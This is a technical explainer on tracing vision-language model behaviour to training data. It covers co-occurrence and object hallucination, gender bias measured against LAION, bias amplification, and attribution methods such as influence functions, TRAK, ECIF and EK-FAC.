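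A second result can also support either reading. Qu and Xie ran the tests on the standard LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder was trained on OpenAI's undisclosed data, but still used PMI from LAION. The correlations were slightly higher, at 0.76 on TextVQA and 0.73 on the open-ended VQAv2 questions. Qu and Xie suggest that web datasets share similar patterns, so investigators could use open data to study models trained on closed data. Udandarao and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that the frequencies of single concepts correlate strongly across datasets. However, the two LLaVA models also share a language model, instruction data and test questions, any of which could have produced the correlations.

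Applying this approach to the closed frontier models of 2026 requires assuming that their training data resemble LAION. That assumption is weaker than it was for OpenAI's original CLIP, because many developers now train on synthetic captions, which use different words from alt-text.

Qu and Xie also found that, on VQAv2 questions whose correct answer is "yes", LLaVA was more likely to answer "yes" when the words of the question had a high PMI (r = 0.77). They interpret this as a bias towards "yes" regardless of what the image contains. The correlation alone doesn't establish such a bias, because a model that recognises familiar combinations better would produce the same result. Questions whose correct answer is "no" can distinguish the two explanations, because a high PMI should make the model more accurate on them if it recognises familiar combinations better, but less accurate if it is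 biased towards "yes".

### Inventing an absent companion

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a benchmark with six questions about each of 500 COCO photographs, in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are in the photograph. Li and colleagues chose the absent objects for the other half in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, and from the objects that most often appear with those in the photograph. With the third method, a question about a keyboard would be likely for a photograph that shows a laptop but no keyboard.

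The published accuracy and recall figures imply the following rates of wrongly answering "yes" about an absent object.

| How the absent objects were chosen | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16% | 27% | 91% |
| Most common in the dataset | 31% | 46% | 95% |
| Most common companions | 45% | 50% | 98% |

The original LLaVA answered "yes" to almost every question, so we can learn little about co-occurrence from its figures. InstructBLIP's error rate rose by 15 points when the questions switched from random objects to common ones, and by another 13 or 14 when they switched to objects that often appear with those in the image. The second rise is the one that bears on the co-occurrence guess, and for MiniGPT-4 it was only 4 points.

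Li and colleagues ranked companions by raw co-occurrence, which favours objects that are common everywhere, but the "most common" questions give a baseline for how much of the effect comes from frequency alone. Missing labels may also be a problem. If COCO's annotators overlooked a keyboard on a cluttered desk, POPE would count a correct "yes" as a hallucination. This error is more likely for a laptop's usual companions than for randomly chosen objects, because the companions are more likely to be present.

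The results also link the behaviour to particular data only indirectly. Li and colleagues counted objects in COCO because developers had built most of these models' instruction data from COCO photographs. They did not count words in the instruction data itself.

#### Counting invented objects in descriptions

A model can also invent objects when it describes a picture freely, as with the keyboard. Li and colleagues examined the objects that four models invented in photographs with a dining table. Across the models, 56% to 66% of these objects were among the ten that appear most often with dining tables in COCO. The dataset labels only 80 kinds of object, so a random choice would fall in the top ten about one time in eight. But across all photographs, roughly half of the objects these models invented were among the ten most common in the dataset. Dining tables usually appear with common things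 such as people and chairs, so much of the overlap could again come from how common those objects are overall.

Later studies narrow the test to the one object that most often appears with another. In *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, Datta and Sundararaman (2025) had LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl describe 2,000 COCO photographs. They found that 20% of the objects LLaVA invented, and 16% of those mPLUG-Owl invented, were the ones that most often accompany something the description had already mentioned. They infer that earlier words in a description can influence later hallucinations.

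*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) reports similar figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Of the objects the model invented, 25.9% were the object that most often co-occurs with one it had described correctly, and 67.9% were among the five that most often do. The study also reports that 98% of invented objects co-occur with correct ones, but this figure is much less informative because, with so few kinds of object and so many photographs, almost any two will appear together somewhere.

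A share of 20% is hard to interpret without knowing what share chance would produce. If a description has already named four objects, each has its own most common companion, so up to four different invented objects would count. A person is probably the most common companion of many objects, so a model that often invented people, whatever the picture showed, would score well on this measure without using co-occurrence. A suitable baseline would draw invented objects at random, in proportion to how often the model invents each one overall, and count how many are the most common companion of an object already named.

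For the keyboard, an investigator can control for frequency by using two kinds of photograph and two objects. Suppose keyboards and umbrellas are about equally common in the data, and umbrellas often appear on beaches. The investigator collects photographs of laptops and photographs of beaches, none containing a separate keyboard or an umbrella, and asks the model about both objects in each one. If co-occurrence matters, the model should report keyboards more often in the laptop photographs and umbrellas more often in the beach photographs. A general tendency to say "keyboard" can't produce this pattern, because it would raise the rate of keyboard reports in both kinds of photograph.

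Co-occurrence may also affect how a model describes relationships between things. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, trace false relationships to a relationship's frequent co-occurrence with its subject, its object or another relationship. Counting object pairs would miss these patterns. In their tests, LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 71% of questions about relationships and 78% of questions about objects in the same photographs.

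#### Rival explanations

Even a well-controlled correlation doesn't establish which training data are responsible. *NoLan* (2026) took photographs in which LLaVA-1.5 had hallucinated and tested its CLIP encoder alone. The encoder usually detected correctly whether the object was present. In those cases, the error arose after the encoder, probably in the language model, so the relevant statistics are those of the instruction data or the text used to train the language model. An investigator who counted laptops and keyboards only in CLIP's training captions might find that they often appear together, as they do in most data about desks, and blame the wrong dataset.

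Familiarity with a particular image may also contribute to hallucination. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) took images from the models' own training data, masked certain objects and asked about them. Models hallucinated more on images they had trained on than on others. General co-occurrence doesn't predict that difference, because when a keyboard is masked, the laptop and desk around it remain visible whether or not the model has seen the photograph before. The model may partly remember what the original image contained.

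Co-occurrence may also matter less as training goes on. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) followed small models as they learned to link words to a described or pictured scene. Early in training, co-occurrence partly explained which words the models had linked. In Transformers, the kind of network that most language models use, later improvements did not track co-occurrence as closely. These models are far smaller than LLaVA, so the result is only a reason to check whether a correlation found at one stage of training holds at the next.

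Recent models still make errors that seem to come from co-occurrence in the training data. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) tested how well leading models could identify what several scenes share. The models hallucinated more when similar objects were present. The researchers suggest that the models may rely on co-occurrence from training, but this is a guess because they measured only the models' behaviour.

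### Gender in LAION-400M and in models

The same method applies to social bias, where the statistic is how often a word accompanies images of women or men. Alt-text often leaves out a person's gender, so counting words isn't enough. Girrbach and colleagues therefore labelled the people in LAION-400M's images, as follows:

1. An object detector, YOLO11, drew 277 million boxes around people. Girrbach and colleagues discarded any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.
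2. Three VLMs labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear, going by appearance.
3. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes on which the three models agreed. (For some of the "mixed" boxes, two out of three were enough.)
4. They used most of these to train a classifier, which then labelled the remaining boxes.

The classifier was right on 97.2% of the selected boxes held back for testing. That figure probably overstates its accuracy, because three models had already agreed on those boxes, so they were mostly clear cases. On two independent datasets it scored 95% and 90%. In a human check of 200 images, the boxes themselves were correct in 82.5%. Random errors of this size would weaken a correlation between data and model, but systematic errors could create one, such as when the classifier sometimes judged a mostly hidden person by their clothes.

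#### Relating the two biases

Girrbach and colleagues compared the data with the models for words that name social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". To measure **dataset bias** for a word, they found all captions that contain it and kept those whose images show only women or only men. The bias is the share of these images that show women.

For CLIP, **model bias** is how much closer the word's embedding lies to images of women than to images of men:

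$$d(c)=\frac{\underset{x\in F}{\text{mean}}\cos(x,c)-\underset{y\in M}{\text{mean}}\cos(y,c)}{\underset{w\in F\cup M}{\text{stddev}}\cos(w,c)}$$

Here $c$ is the embedding of the word, $F$ is a set of embedded images of women, and $M$ is a set of embedded images of men. A positive value means that CLIP associates the word more with women.

The researchers then fitted a straight line to predict model bias from dataset bias, using 2,261 categories that each appear at least 100 times in the captions. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the line accounted for 71% of the variance in model bias (R² = 0.71) when the images of women and men came from LAION-400M itself. R² was 0.57 and 0.64 when the images came from two other collections. Correlations were lower for a second word list with more adjectives.

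For Stable Diffusion, the researchers generated pictures for each category until 100 showed exactly one person whose gender was clear, up to a limit of 500 pictures. They measured model bias as the share of women in these pictures. R² was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. Both versions learned from parts of LAION-5B, so the LAION-400M figures are a stand-in for their real training data.

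Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that co-occurrence can linearly predict 60–70% of gender bias in the models. These percentages are R² values, which measure how well dataset bias predicts the differences between categories, not how much of the bias the data caused. Suppose that women make up 20%, 40% and 60% of the training images for three occupations, and 0%, 20% and 40% of the generated ones. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 1. The share of women is still 20 percentage points lower in the generated images than in the training images for every occupation, but this gap does not lower R².

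The unexplained 30–40% is no easier to interpret. Girrbach and colleagues attribute a significant part of it to more complicated effects of the data or to amplification by the models. For example, if "nurse" often appears in captions with "midwife", and "midwife" accompanies images of women, "nurse" may indirectly pick up some of that association. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points, so nonlinearity explains little of the remainder. Labelling mistakes and the choice of test images, which are not model biases, also lower R², as the range from 0.57 to 0.71 shows.

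If a CLIP model learned only from LAION-400M, its behaviour can reasonably be attributed to that dataset as a whole. An experiment that changes the data is needed to test whether the direct pairing of a word with images of women causes the behaviour, or merely correlates with other patterns in the same captions that do. Stable Diffusion's behaviour is harder to attribute even to its dataset as a whole, because version 1 uses a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from undisclosed data.

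The analysis gave no clear result for race and ethnicity because too few captions combined a social category with images of people labelled as non-white, and human annotators often disagree about those labels. Still, among LAION-400M images whose captions contain crime-related words, people labelled Middle Eastern make up about three times their usual share. Without a measured link between this pattern and model behaviour, it is only a plausible reason why a CLIP model might associate these people with crime.

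### Choosing what to compare the model with

When dataset bias and model bias are both percentages, an investigator can ask whether the model exaggerates what it learned. Researchers call this bias amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied it in Stable Diffusion with the formula

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

Here $G$ is the percentage of women among the generated images for an occupation, and $T$ is the percentage among the training images. Each term measures the distance from an even split, so $A$ is positive if the generated images are more lopsided than the training images.

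When they asked for engineers, 10% of the generated images showed women. Among all training images whose captions mention an engineer, 25% did. Amplification is therefore

$$A=|10-50|-|25-50|=40-25=15 \text{ points}$$

But many of those captions also give the person's gender, as in "female engineer", and the prompts did not. In captions with a gender word, 40% of the engineers were women. In captions without one, 10% were. If the comparison includes only captions that resemble the prompt in this respect, the result is

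$$A=|10-50|-|10-50|=0$$

The model, the prompt and the generated images are the same in both calculations. Only the choice of training images has changed.

Reporting bias explains why the two kinds of caption differ, since people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In LAION, 68% of captions for images of female mechanics included a gender word, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Leaving out captions with gender words therefore removes a larger share of the women than of the men from the comparison.

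Seshadri and colleagues repeated the calculation for 62 occupations and four prompts, with 500 training images per occupation and 500 generated images for each prompt. Captions differ from prompts in other ways. A caption containing "president" may refer to the president of a basketball team, whereas the model generated images of heads of state for the prompt. So they also selected the captions whose wording was closest to the prompt, as measured by a text-embedding model. The table below gives the average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

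| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Random sample that mentions the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Those in the sample without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Closest in wording, without gender words | 4.35 points |

The reverse approach, using the training captions themselves as prompts, reduced amplification to 0.68 points. The figure is low partly because some captions specify a gender, which the model followed 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

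About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the captions resemble the prompts. The remaining 4.35 points could be real amplification or differences that the matching missed. This remainder also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero, with "A photo of the face of" an occupation, and 8.72 points with "A portrait photo of". One phrase produced mostly male attorneys and another mostly female ones, so results from a single prompt are weak evidence of what the model has learned.

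The study has limitations. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations that skewed toward one gender in the training data and the other in the output, because the formula can't describe a reversal. They also used CLIP to classify gender in both sets of images, so its errors affect both sides of the comparison. Selecting captions by similarity could add bias, because the embedding model may have its own associations between occupations and gender.

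Both comparisons are valid. Whichever one is used, 10% of the model's pictures of engineers show women. The 15-point gap correctly measures how far those pictures under-represent women relative to everything LAION contains about engineers. It is misleading as evidence that training or the model's design adds bias of its own, because the gap is zero when the pictures are compared with captions like the prompt, and the model could have reached the same result by copying those captions.

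The same choice arises with the false keyboard. Suppose, with invented figures, that LLaVA mentions a separate keyboard in 18% of its detailed descriptions of laptops, while 2% of LAION's laptop captions mention one. The model then seems to exaggerate the link ninefold. But alt-text is short, and LLaVA learned to write detailed descriptions from its instruction data. If 15% of the detailed laptop descriptions in that data mention a separate keyboard, the model is mostly reproducing that pattern. The investigator should then look for the cause in the instruction data, starting by counting the descriptions that mention a keyboard that isn't in the photograph.

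## Tracing one output to training examples

Training data attribution scores every training example for its effect on a single output. Unlike a count of the descriptions that mention a keyboard, it addresses which of them, if any, led the model to report one in this photograph.

The investigator first has to express the output as a number. For a generative VLM, a good choice is the loss on the word "keyboard", which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that word given the photograph and the earlier words. The loss on the whole description would be a poor choice because most of it comes from words like "laptop", "desk" and "the". The same problem affects training texts because, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), gradient methods score a text by its average loss over all tokens.

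### Nearest neighbours

The cheapest approach is to embed the photograph and its description with CLIP and retrieve the training pairs with the closest embeddings. This takes one pass through the encoders per training pair and no gradients. It often turns up plausible candidates, but similarity is not influence:

- The search ranks a photograph equally high whether or not the model was trained on it.
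- The model may have handled a similar example well already, so that training on it changed almost nothing.
- A similar example may have pushed the model the other way. A desk photograph whose description correctly lists a laptop and a lamp, and no keyboard, would be a close neighbour that made "keyboard" less likely.

Park and colleagues measured the difference between similarity and influence in a language model they had fine-tuned on short factual texts. BM25, a standard word-matching search method, was much better than their own method, TRAK, at finding the texts that stated a given fact. They then removed the texts each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on 50 questions it had previously answered correctly fell by 10% with BM25's selection and by 34% with TRAK's. Removing every text labelled as stating the fact lowered accuracy by only 12%. They suggest one possible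 reason is that a model can learn from texts that don't state the fact. For example, a text about a Bulgarian can help it learn to call a person from Korea "Korean".

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for small language models trained from scratch. The examples that three attribution methods ranked as influential were relevant on average, but did not always have the property under study. So an investigator shouldn't dismiss a highly ranked example just because it doesn't mention a keyboard.

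### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of one training example without retraining the model. According to *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), the concept comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and most modern attribution methods rely on it.

Suppose training has found the model weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, $L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i,\theta)$. If we give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, the new model weights $\theta_\varepsilon$ minimise $L(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$.

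1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla\ell(z,\theta_\varepsilon)=0$.
2. Because $\varepsilon$ is small, $\theta_\varepsilon$ is close to $\hat\theta$, where $\nabla L$ was zero. So $\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon)\approx H(\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how the loss curves as the weights move.
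3. Write $g$ for the gradient of the example's loss at $\hat\theta$. Then $H(\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta)+\varepsilon g\approx 0$, which gives $\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$.
4. Write $g_*$ for the gradient of the target loss, here the loss on "keyboard". The target loss changes by $g_*^\top(\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta)\approx-\varepsilon\,g_*^\top H^{-1}g$.

Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of the example on the target:

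$$I=-g_*^\top H^{-1}g$$

If $I$ is negative, giving the example more weight lowers the target loss and makes "keyboard" more likely. Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, which changes the target loss by about $-I/n$. Published formulas differ in sign, and Park and colleagues omit the minus. Scoring the target as if it were a training example is a quick way to check a program's sign convention, since training on an output should make that output more likely.

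#### A model with two weights

A model with only two weights might have a target gradient of $g_*=(1,1)$ and curvature $H=\text{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, so its loss would curve four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second.

| Example | Gradient $g$ | Dot product $g_*^\top g$ | $H^{-1}g$ | Influence $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | (0.25, 2) | −2.25 |

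The plain dot product ranks A first. The influence function ranks B first because it accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain each weight. A pushes hard on the first weight, but even a small change to that weight sharply raises the loss on other examples, so it doesn't move far. B pushes on the second weight, which the other examples constrain less.

With 1,000 training examples, removing B would raise the target loss by 0.00225 and lower the probability of "keyboard" by about 0.2%. An example can therefore rank high even if removing it alone would barely change the output. If the effects add up, as the method assumes, removing 100 examples like B would lower that probability by about 20%.

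#### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Large networks usually meet neither condition. Yao and colleagues tried to apply the true Hessian to a fine-tuned VLM with an iterative solver and found that the loss curved downwards in many directions. The largest influence score rose from 0.19 after 10 solver steps to 0.35 after 40 and 3.31 after 160. None of the ten highest-ranked examples after 10 steps were in the top ten after 160. Practical methods therefore replace the Hessian with an approximation that never has negative curvature.

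### Why contrastive models are harder

The derivation also assumes that each example has its own term in the loss, whose weight can change while the other terms stay the same. This holds for a generative VLM, where the loss on one answer doesn't involve other answers, but not for CLIP, where each pair also appears in the loss of every other pair in its training batch.

The three-pair batch from the first section shows the size of this effect. As a positive, the laptop pair has penalties of 0.26 for the photograph and 0.11 for the caption, because they don't match each other with certainty. The pair is also a negative for the other two pairs, because the model has to avoid matching the laptop photograph with "coffee on my desk". Removing the laptop pair from the batch would lower the coffee and dog pairs' penalties by 0.23 in total. Nearly half of that comes from the laptop photograph's fairly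 high similarity to the coffee caption.

The laptop pair's role as a negative accounts for almost two-fifths of the 0.60 that the pair adds to the loss. This shows that the negative role can be too large to ignore, although it doesn't measure influence, which depends on gradients rather than the size of the loss. The negative role's contribution depends on which other pairs were in the batch, and developers rarely publish that information.

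### TRAK

Park and colleagues deal with contrastive training by treating it as classification. Choosing the right caption for a photograph from a batch of N captions is a classification problem with N classes, and choosing the right photograph for a caption is another. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two correct choices, TRAK uses this number as the model's output for a pair:

$$f=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}+\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

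In the three-pair batch, the laptop photograph has $p_1=0.77$ and its caption has $p_2=0.90$, so $f$ is about 3.4. An investigator would compute $f$ for the photograph of the lone laptop and the caption "a laptop and a keyboard" to explain why CLIP matches them.

The method then has five steps:

1. **Linearise.** TRAK approximates $f$ as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. The gradient of $f$ on each example then acts as that example's list of input features, and the model becomes a logistic regression, for which statisticians already have a good influence formula.
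2. **Project.** A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to shorten it to a few thousand numbers. A classic theorem guarantees that this roughly preserves dot products with high probability.
3. **Score.** With $\varphi_i$ as the shortened gradient of training example $i$, $\varphi_*$ as that of the target, and $\Phi$ as the matrix whose rows are all the $\varphi_i$, the score in ordinary classification is

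$$\text{score}_i=\varphi_*^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\varphi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

4. **Average.** TRAK combines the results from several models, each trained on a random subset of the data.
5. **Trim.** It sets small scores to zero, on the assumption that most examples don't matter to a given output.

In the TRAK score, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. The factor $1-p_i$ shrinks the score of a training example the model already gets right, which is one thing a nearest-neighbour search doesn't do. A positive score means the example helped.

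Two training runs on the same data can behave differently by chance, so Park and colleagues average scores over several models. The averaged scores describe what the dataset and training method tend to produce, which may differ from what happened in the released model that wrote "keyboard". Averaging also requires having several models. In tests on small image classifiers, 100 checkpoints from five training runs gave scores almost as good as 100 separate runs did, so a developer who saved checkpoints could avoid most of the retraining.

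#### The removal test on COCO

Park and colleagues trained small CLIP-style models from scratch on COCO and randomly picked 100 image-caption pairs from its validation set. For each pair, they removed the training examples with the highest scores, retrained from scratch ten times, and measured how far the cosine similarity between the target image and its caption fell.

| How they chose the 400 removed examples | Average fall in similarity |
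|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space | 0.11 |
| TracIn (sums gradient dot products over checkpoints) | No significant effect |

The 400 examples are less than 0.5% of the training set. TracIn's result also serves as a control, showing that removing 400 examples has little effect unless they are the right ones. The test is strong evidence that TRAK can find a group of examples that a particular match depends on, but it doesn't show that each of the 400 mattered.

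It also covers only a small model trained on clean captions. The design requires about 1,000 training runs for each combination of method and number of removed examples, which is possible on COCO but not on LAION-2B. In web data, near-duplicates of an influential pair might also remain after it is removed and influence the output in its place.

### Separating a pair's two roles

*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) presents ECIF, a method that computes two influences for each pair, one as a positive and one as a negative. The positive role is simple to handle because the pair's own two loss terms can receive extra weight like any others.

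For the negative role, ECIF multiplies the pair's entries in the other pairs' denominators by a factor $\zeta$. Lowering $\zeta$ from 1 to 0 removes the pair as a negative. A first-order approximation of the resulting change is the total probability that the model wrongly assigns to this pair when it matches the others. (The preprint prints the fraction for this probability upside down, apparently by mistake.) In the three-pair batch, this total is 0.22 for the laptop pair, close to the true change of 0.23. ECIF then takes the gradient of the quantity for each role, multiplies it by $-H^{-1}$ as before, and adds the two results to estimate the effect of removing the pair. The theoretical bound on the estimate's error holds only for convex losses, and CLIP's loss is not convex.

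The researchers fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on small classification sets with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and freezes the rest. In one experiment, they removed 10% of the examples and compared ECIF's estimate of the resulting model with a model retrained without them. On Food101, a set of food photographs, the estimated model had an accuracy of 84.87% and the retrained model 84.93%. The estimate took about a tenth as long as retraining.

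That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method that always predicted no change would have done about as well. Removing 10% of the examples hardly affected accuracy, whichever ones were removed. Retrained accuracy was 84.93% after removing random examples, 84.80% after removing those ECIF rated most valuable, and 84.83% after removing those it rated most harmful.

Removing more data gave clearer results. Removing up to 30% of Food101 in order of estimated value lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 84.1%, whereas removing 30% at random slightly raised it. When the researchers removed less than 40% of ANIMAL-10N, a set of animal photographs with about 6% wrong labels, removing the examples that ECIF rated harmful gave accuracy more than 10 points higher than random removal. It also beat removal by CLIP score on this dataset, which makes sense because a CLIP score doesn't measure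 how a pair affected the model.

#### Finding mismatched pairs

To detect mismatched pairs, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 10% to 30% of the examples in two simple image sets, then scored each pair by how much it raised the loss on trusted examples. The eight pairs with the highest scores were all mislabelled. With 20% wrong labels, eight pairs chosen at random would all be mislabelled only about three times in a million, so the scores clearly help identify wrong labels. But eight correct detections give little indication of how many of the thousands of wrong labels the method would find. Labelling a truck as a cat is also a much cruder error than writing a caption that gets the laptop right but the keyboard wrong.

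Mismatched pairs make a single error harder to explain because they produce large gradients and can rank high for many unrelated outputs. To explain one error, ECIF allows every example the same total change to the weights and looks for the one that would most affect the chosen output. The examples it found resembled the misclassified images in shape or texture. The researchers judged this by eye and didn't remove the examples to see whether the errors went away. A nearest-neighbour search would also return images that look alike, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

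### Making curvature affordable with EK-FAC

For generative VLMs, the loss is simpler but the models are larger. Yao and colleagues computed influence over about 600 million weights. The full Hessian would have 360 quadrillion entries and need more than a million terabytes of storage, so they approximated it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer separately and makes use of how that layer's gradient is computed.

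In a linear layer, the gradient at each token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input $u$ and the gradient $\delta$ at its output. EK-FAC stores statistics about these two vectors instead of statistics about every pair of weights:

1. Run a sample of training examples through the model and average $uu^\top$ into a matrix $A$ and $\delta\delta^\top$ into a matrix $S$.
2. Find the eigenvectors of each matrix, $Q_A$ and $Q_S$. Together they define a new set of directions in which the layer's weights can move.
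3. Measure how strongly the gradients of single examples vary along each of these directions, and use the results $\Lambda$ as the curvatures. This is the "eigenvalue correction". The older method, K-FAC, derives the curvatures from $A$ and $S$ alone.
4. For a layer gradient arranged as a matrix $V$, rotate it into the new directions, divide each entry by its curvature, and rotate it back:

$$H^{-1}g\;\approx\;Q_S\left(\frac{Q_S^\top V Q_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right)Q_A^\top$$

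The division in the middle plays the same role as dividing by 2 and 0.5 in the two-weight example. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, $A$ and $S$ have 8.4 million entries between them, while the layer's exact curvature matrix would have 17.6 trillion. However, EK-FAC ignores any interaction between layers.

The small number $\lambda$, called damping, stops nearly flat directions from dominating the result, but its value can change the ranking. In the two-weight example, damping of 1 gives A a magnitude of 0.67 and B 0.83, so B still leads. Damping of 10 gives A 0.17 and B 0.14, so A leads. With heavy damping, the curvatures hardly matter, and the method in effect compares plain dot products.

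Yao and colleagues found this failure in one of the alternatives they tried, which estimated curvature from the gradients of only 32 examples. The method passed the usual numerical checks, and its rankings barely changed when they used different examples. But the target gradient after curvature correction had a cosine similarity of 0.987 with the uncorrected one, so the correction had almost no effect. A stable ranking therefore doesn't show that a method takes curvature into account.

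In settings small enough to compute the target curvature exactly, EK-FAC's results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the exact ones. This supports EK-FAC as an approximation of curvature, but it doesn't show that the influence scores match the effects of retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which that match was weak.

### What attribution costs

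Storage is the more obvious obstacle. The 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5 has a gradient of 7 billion numbers for every training example, or 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Keeping one for each of the 665,000 instruction examples would take over 9,000 terabytes. The same gradients would fit in 11 gigabytes if each were shortened to 4,000 numbers, a length Park and colleagues used for small image classifiers. A model as large as LLaVA may need longer shortened gradients to preserve the ranking of training examples.

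*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that can also store a gradient exactly in less space, by keeping the vectors $u$ and $\delta$ for each token instead of their product. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a text of 512 tokens, this takes 4.2 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. The saving disappears at 2,048 tokens. Images often add hundreds of tokens to a sequence, so VLMs benefit less than text models do.

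Computing the gradients takes a forward and a backward pass for every training example, about as much computation as training on the whole dataset once. The investigator can reuse the stored gradients and curvature statistics for other outputs of the same model, so the second trace takes far less computation than the first. Methods that average over several models or checkpoints repeat the initial computation for each one.

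Memory limits the size of the models that can be traced. Yao and colleagues report that models of about 2 billion weights were close to the limit of the single GPU they used. dattri-LLM ran K-FAC and EK-FAC on text models of up to 110 billion weights with four large GPUs, after shortening the gradients. Each run scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, which is enough to measure speed and memory use, but a full search of such a model's training data would involve many millions of sequences.

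#### Shortcuts and what they miss

Yao and colleagues saved computation by filtering. For each output, they first ranked all training examples by the plain dot product of gradients, then applied EK-FAC only to the top-ranked ones. EK-FAC cannot recover an example that the filter drops. In the two-weight example, a filter that kept one candidate would keep A and discard B, even though B is more influential. The filter also ranks large positive dot products highest, so it tends to drop examples that made the output less likely.

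*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* proposes a way to avoid computing gradients for the training examples. The researchers train one copy of the finished model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely. They then rank the training examples by how much their loss differs between the copies. This takes two forward passes per example and almost no storage. For a single small step of ordinary gradient descent, though, the difference is proportional to the plain dot product of the gradients, which ignores curvature. This may not hold when the copies are trained for longer.

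### Which training data each method reaches

An attribution score covers only the examples in the dataset that the investigator searches.

| Method and study | Model | Training data scored |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, Park and colleagues | Small CLIP-style model | All of it (COCO) |
| ECIF | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Small fine-tuning sets |
| EK-FAC, Yao and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B | Fine-tuning sets for three tasks |
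| Three methods, Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2-type text models | Pre-training text, 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens |

None of these experiments traces a VLM's output to web-scale pre-training data. The closest work is on text models, and its 5.6 billion tokens are few by current standards.

Yao and colleagues' study is the most relevant to the false keyboard because it traces single outputs of generative VLMs. They fine-tuned each model on photographs taken by blind people, chest X-rays, or questions about everyday scenes. For a photograph of a medicine bottle, the top-ranked examples included cough medicine and similar containers. For one wrong answer about a scene, the top-ranked examples shared a prominent visual feature associated with the mistake. The rankings look sensible in these selected cases, but without a removal test they don't show that the examples caused the outputs.

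What fine-tuning data can explain depends on what the model could already do. Gemma answered 40% of the scene questions correctly before fine-tuning and 59% after, so the ability it needed for many of its answers probably came from pre-training data that the trace didn't cover. The method would still return a ranked list for each of those answers, because it ranks whatever examples it receives.

*Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (2025) also applies gradient-based influence to a VLM's training data, but uses it to choose data. It scores each training example against validation sets that each represent a capability, and assigns the example to every capability it influences about equally strongly. This could identify instruction data that affect object recognition in general, but it wouldn't explain a single output, such as the keyboard.

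For LLaVA-1.5, an investigator could score the connector captions and the instruction examples, but not the undisclosed image-text pairs used to train its image encoder. Researchers have also rebuilt LLaVA with an encoder trained on LAION, whose pairs are mostly available, but a trace through these versions would have to cover two stages of training. Removing a LAION pair changes the encoder, which changes everything the connector and language model learn afterwards. Applying the influence formula once to the finished encoder leaves out the effect on this later learning.

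### What a vague caption hides

A high score shows that a training pair mattered, according to the method, but not what the model learned from it. In one of Park and colleagues' COCO examples, the target image shows giraffes, but its caption only mentions "a couple of animals". The nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space all show giraffes. The examples with the highest TRAK scores have captions that contain the same phrase, but their images don't always show giraffes. Park and colleagues suggest that this may be because the target caption doesn't mention giraffes. The model could have learned from these examples that the phrase fits any two animals, or that it fits a certain sort of outdoor scene, and the scores are the same in either case.

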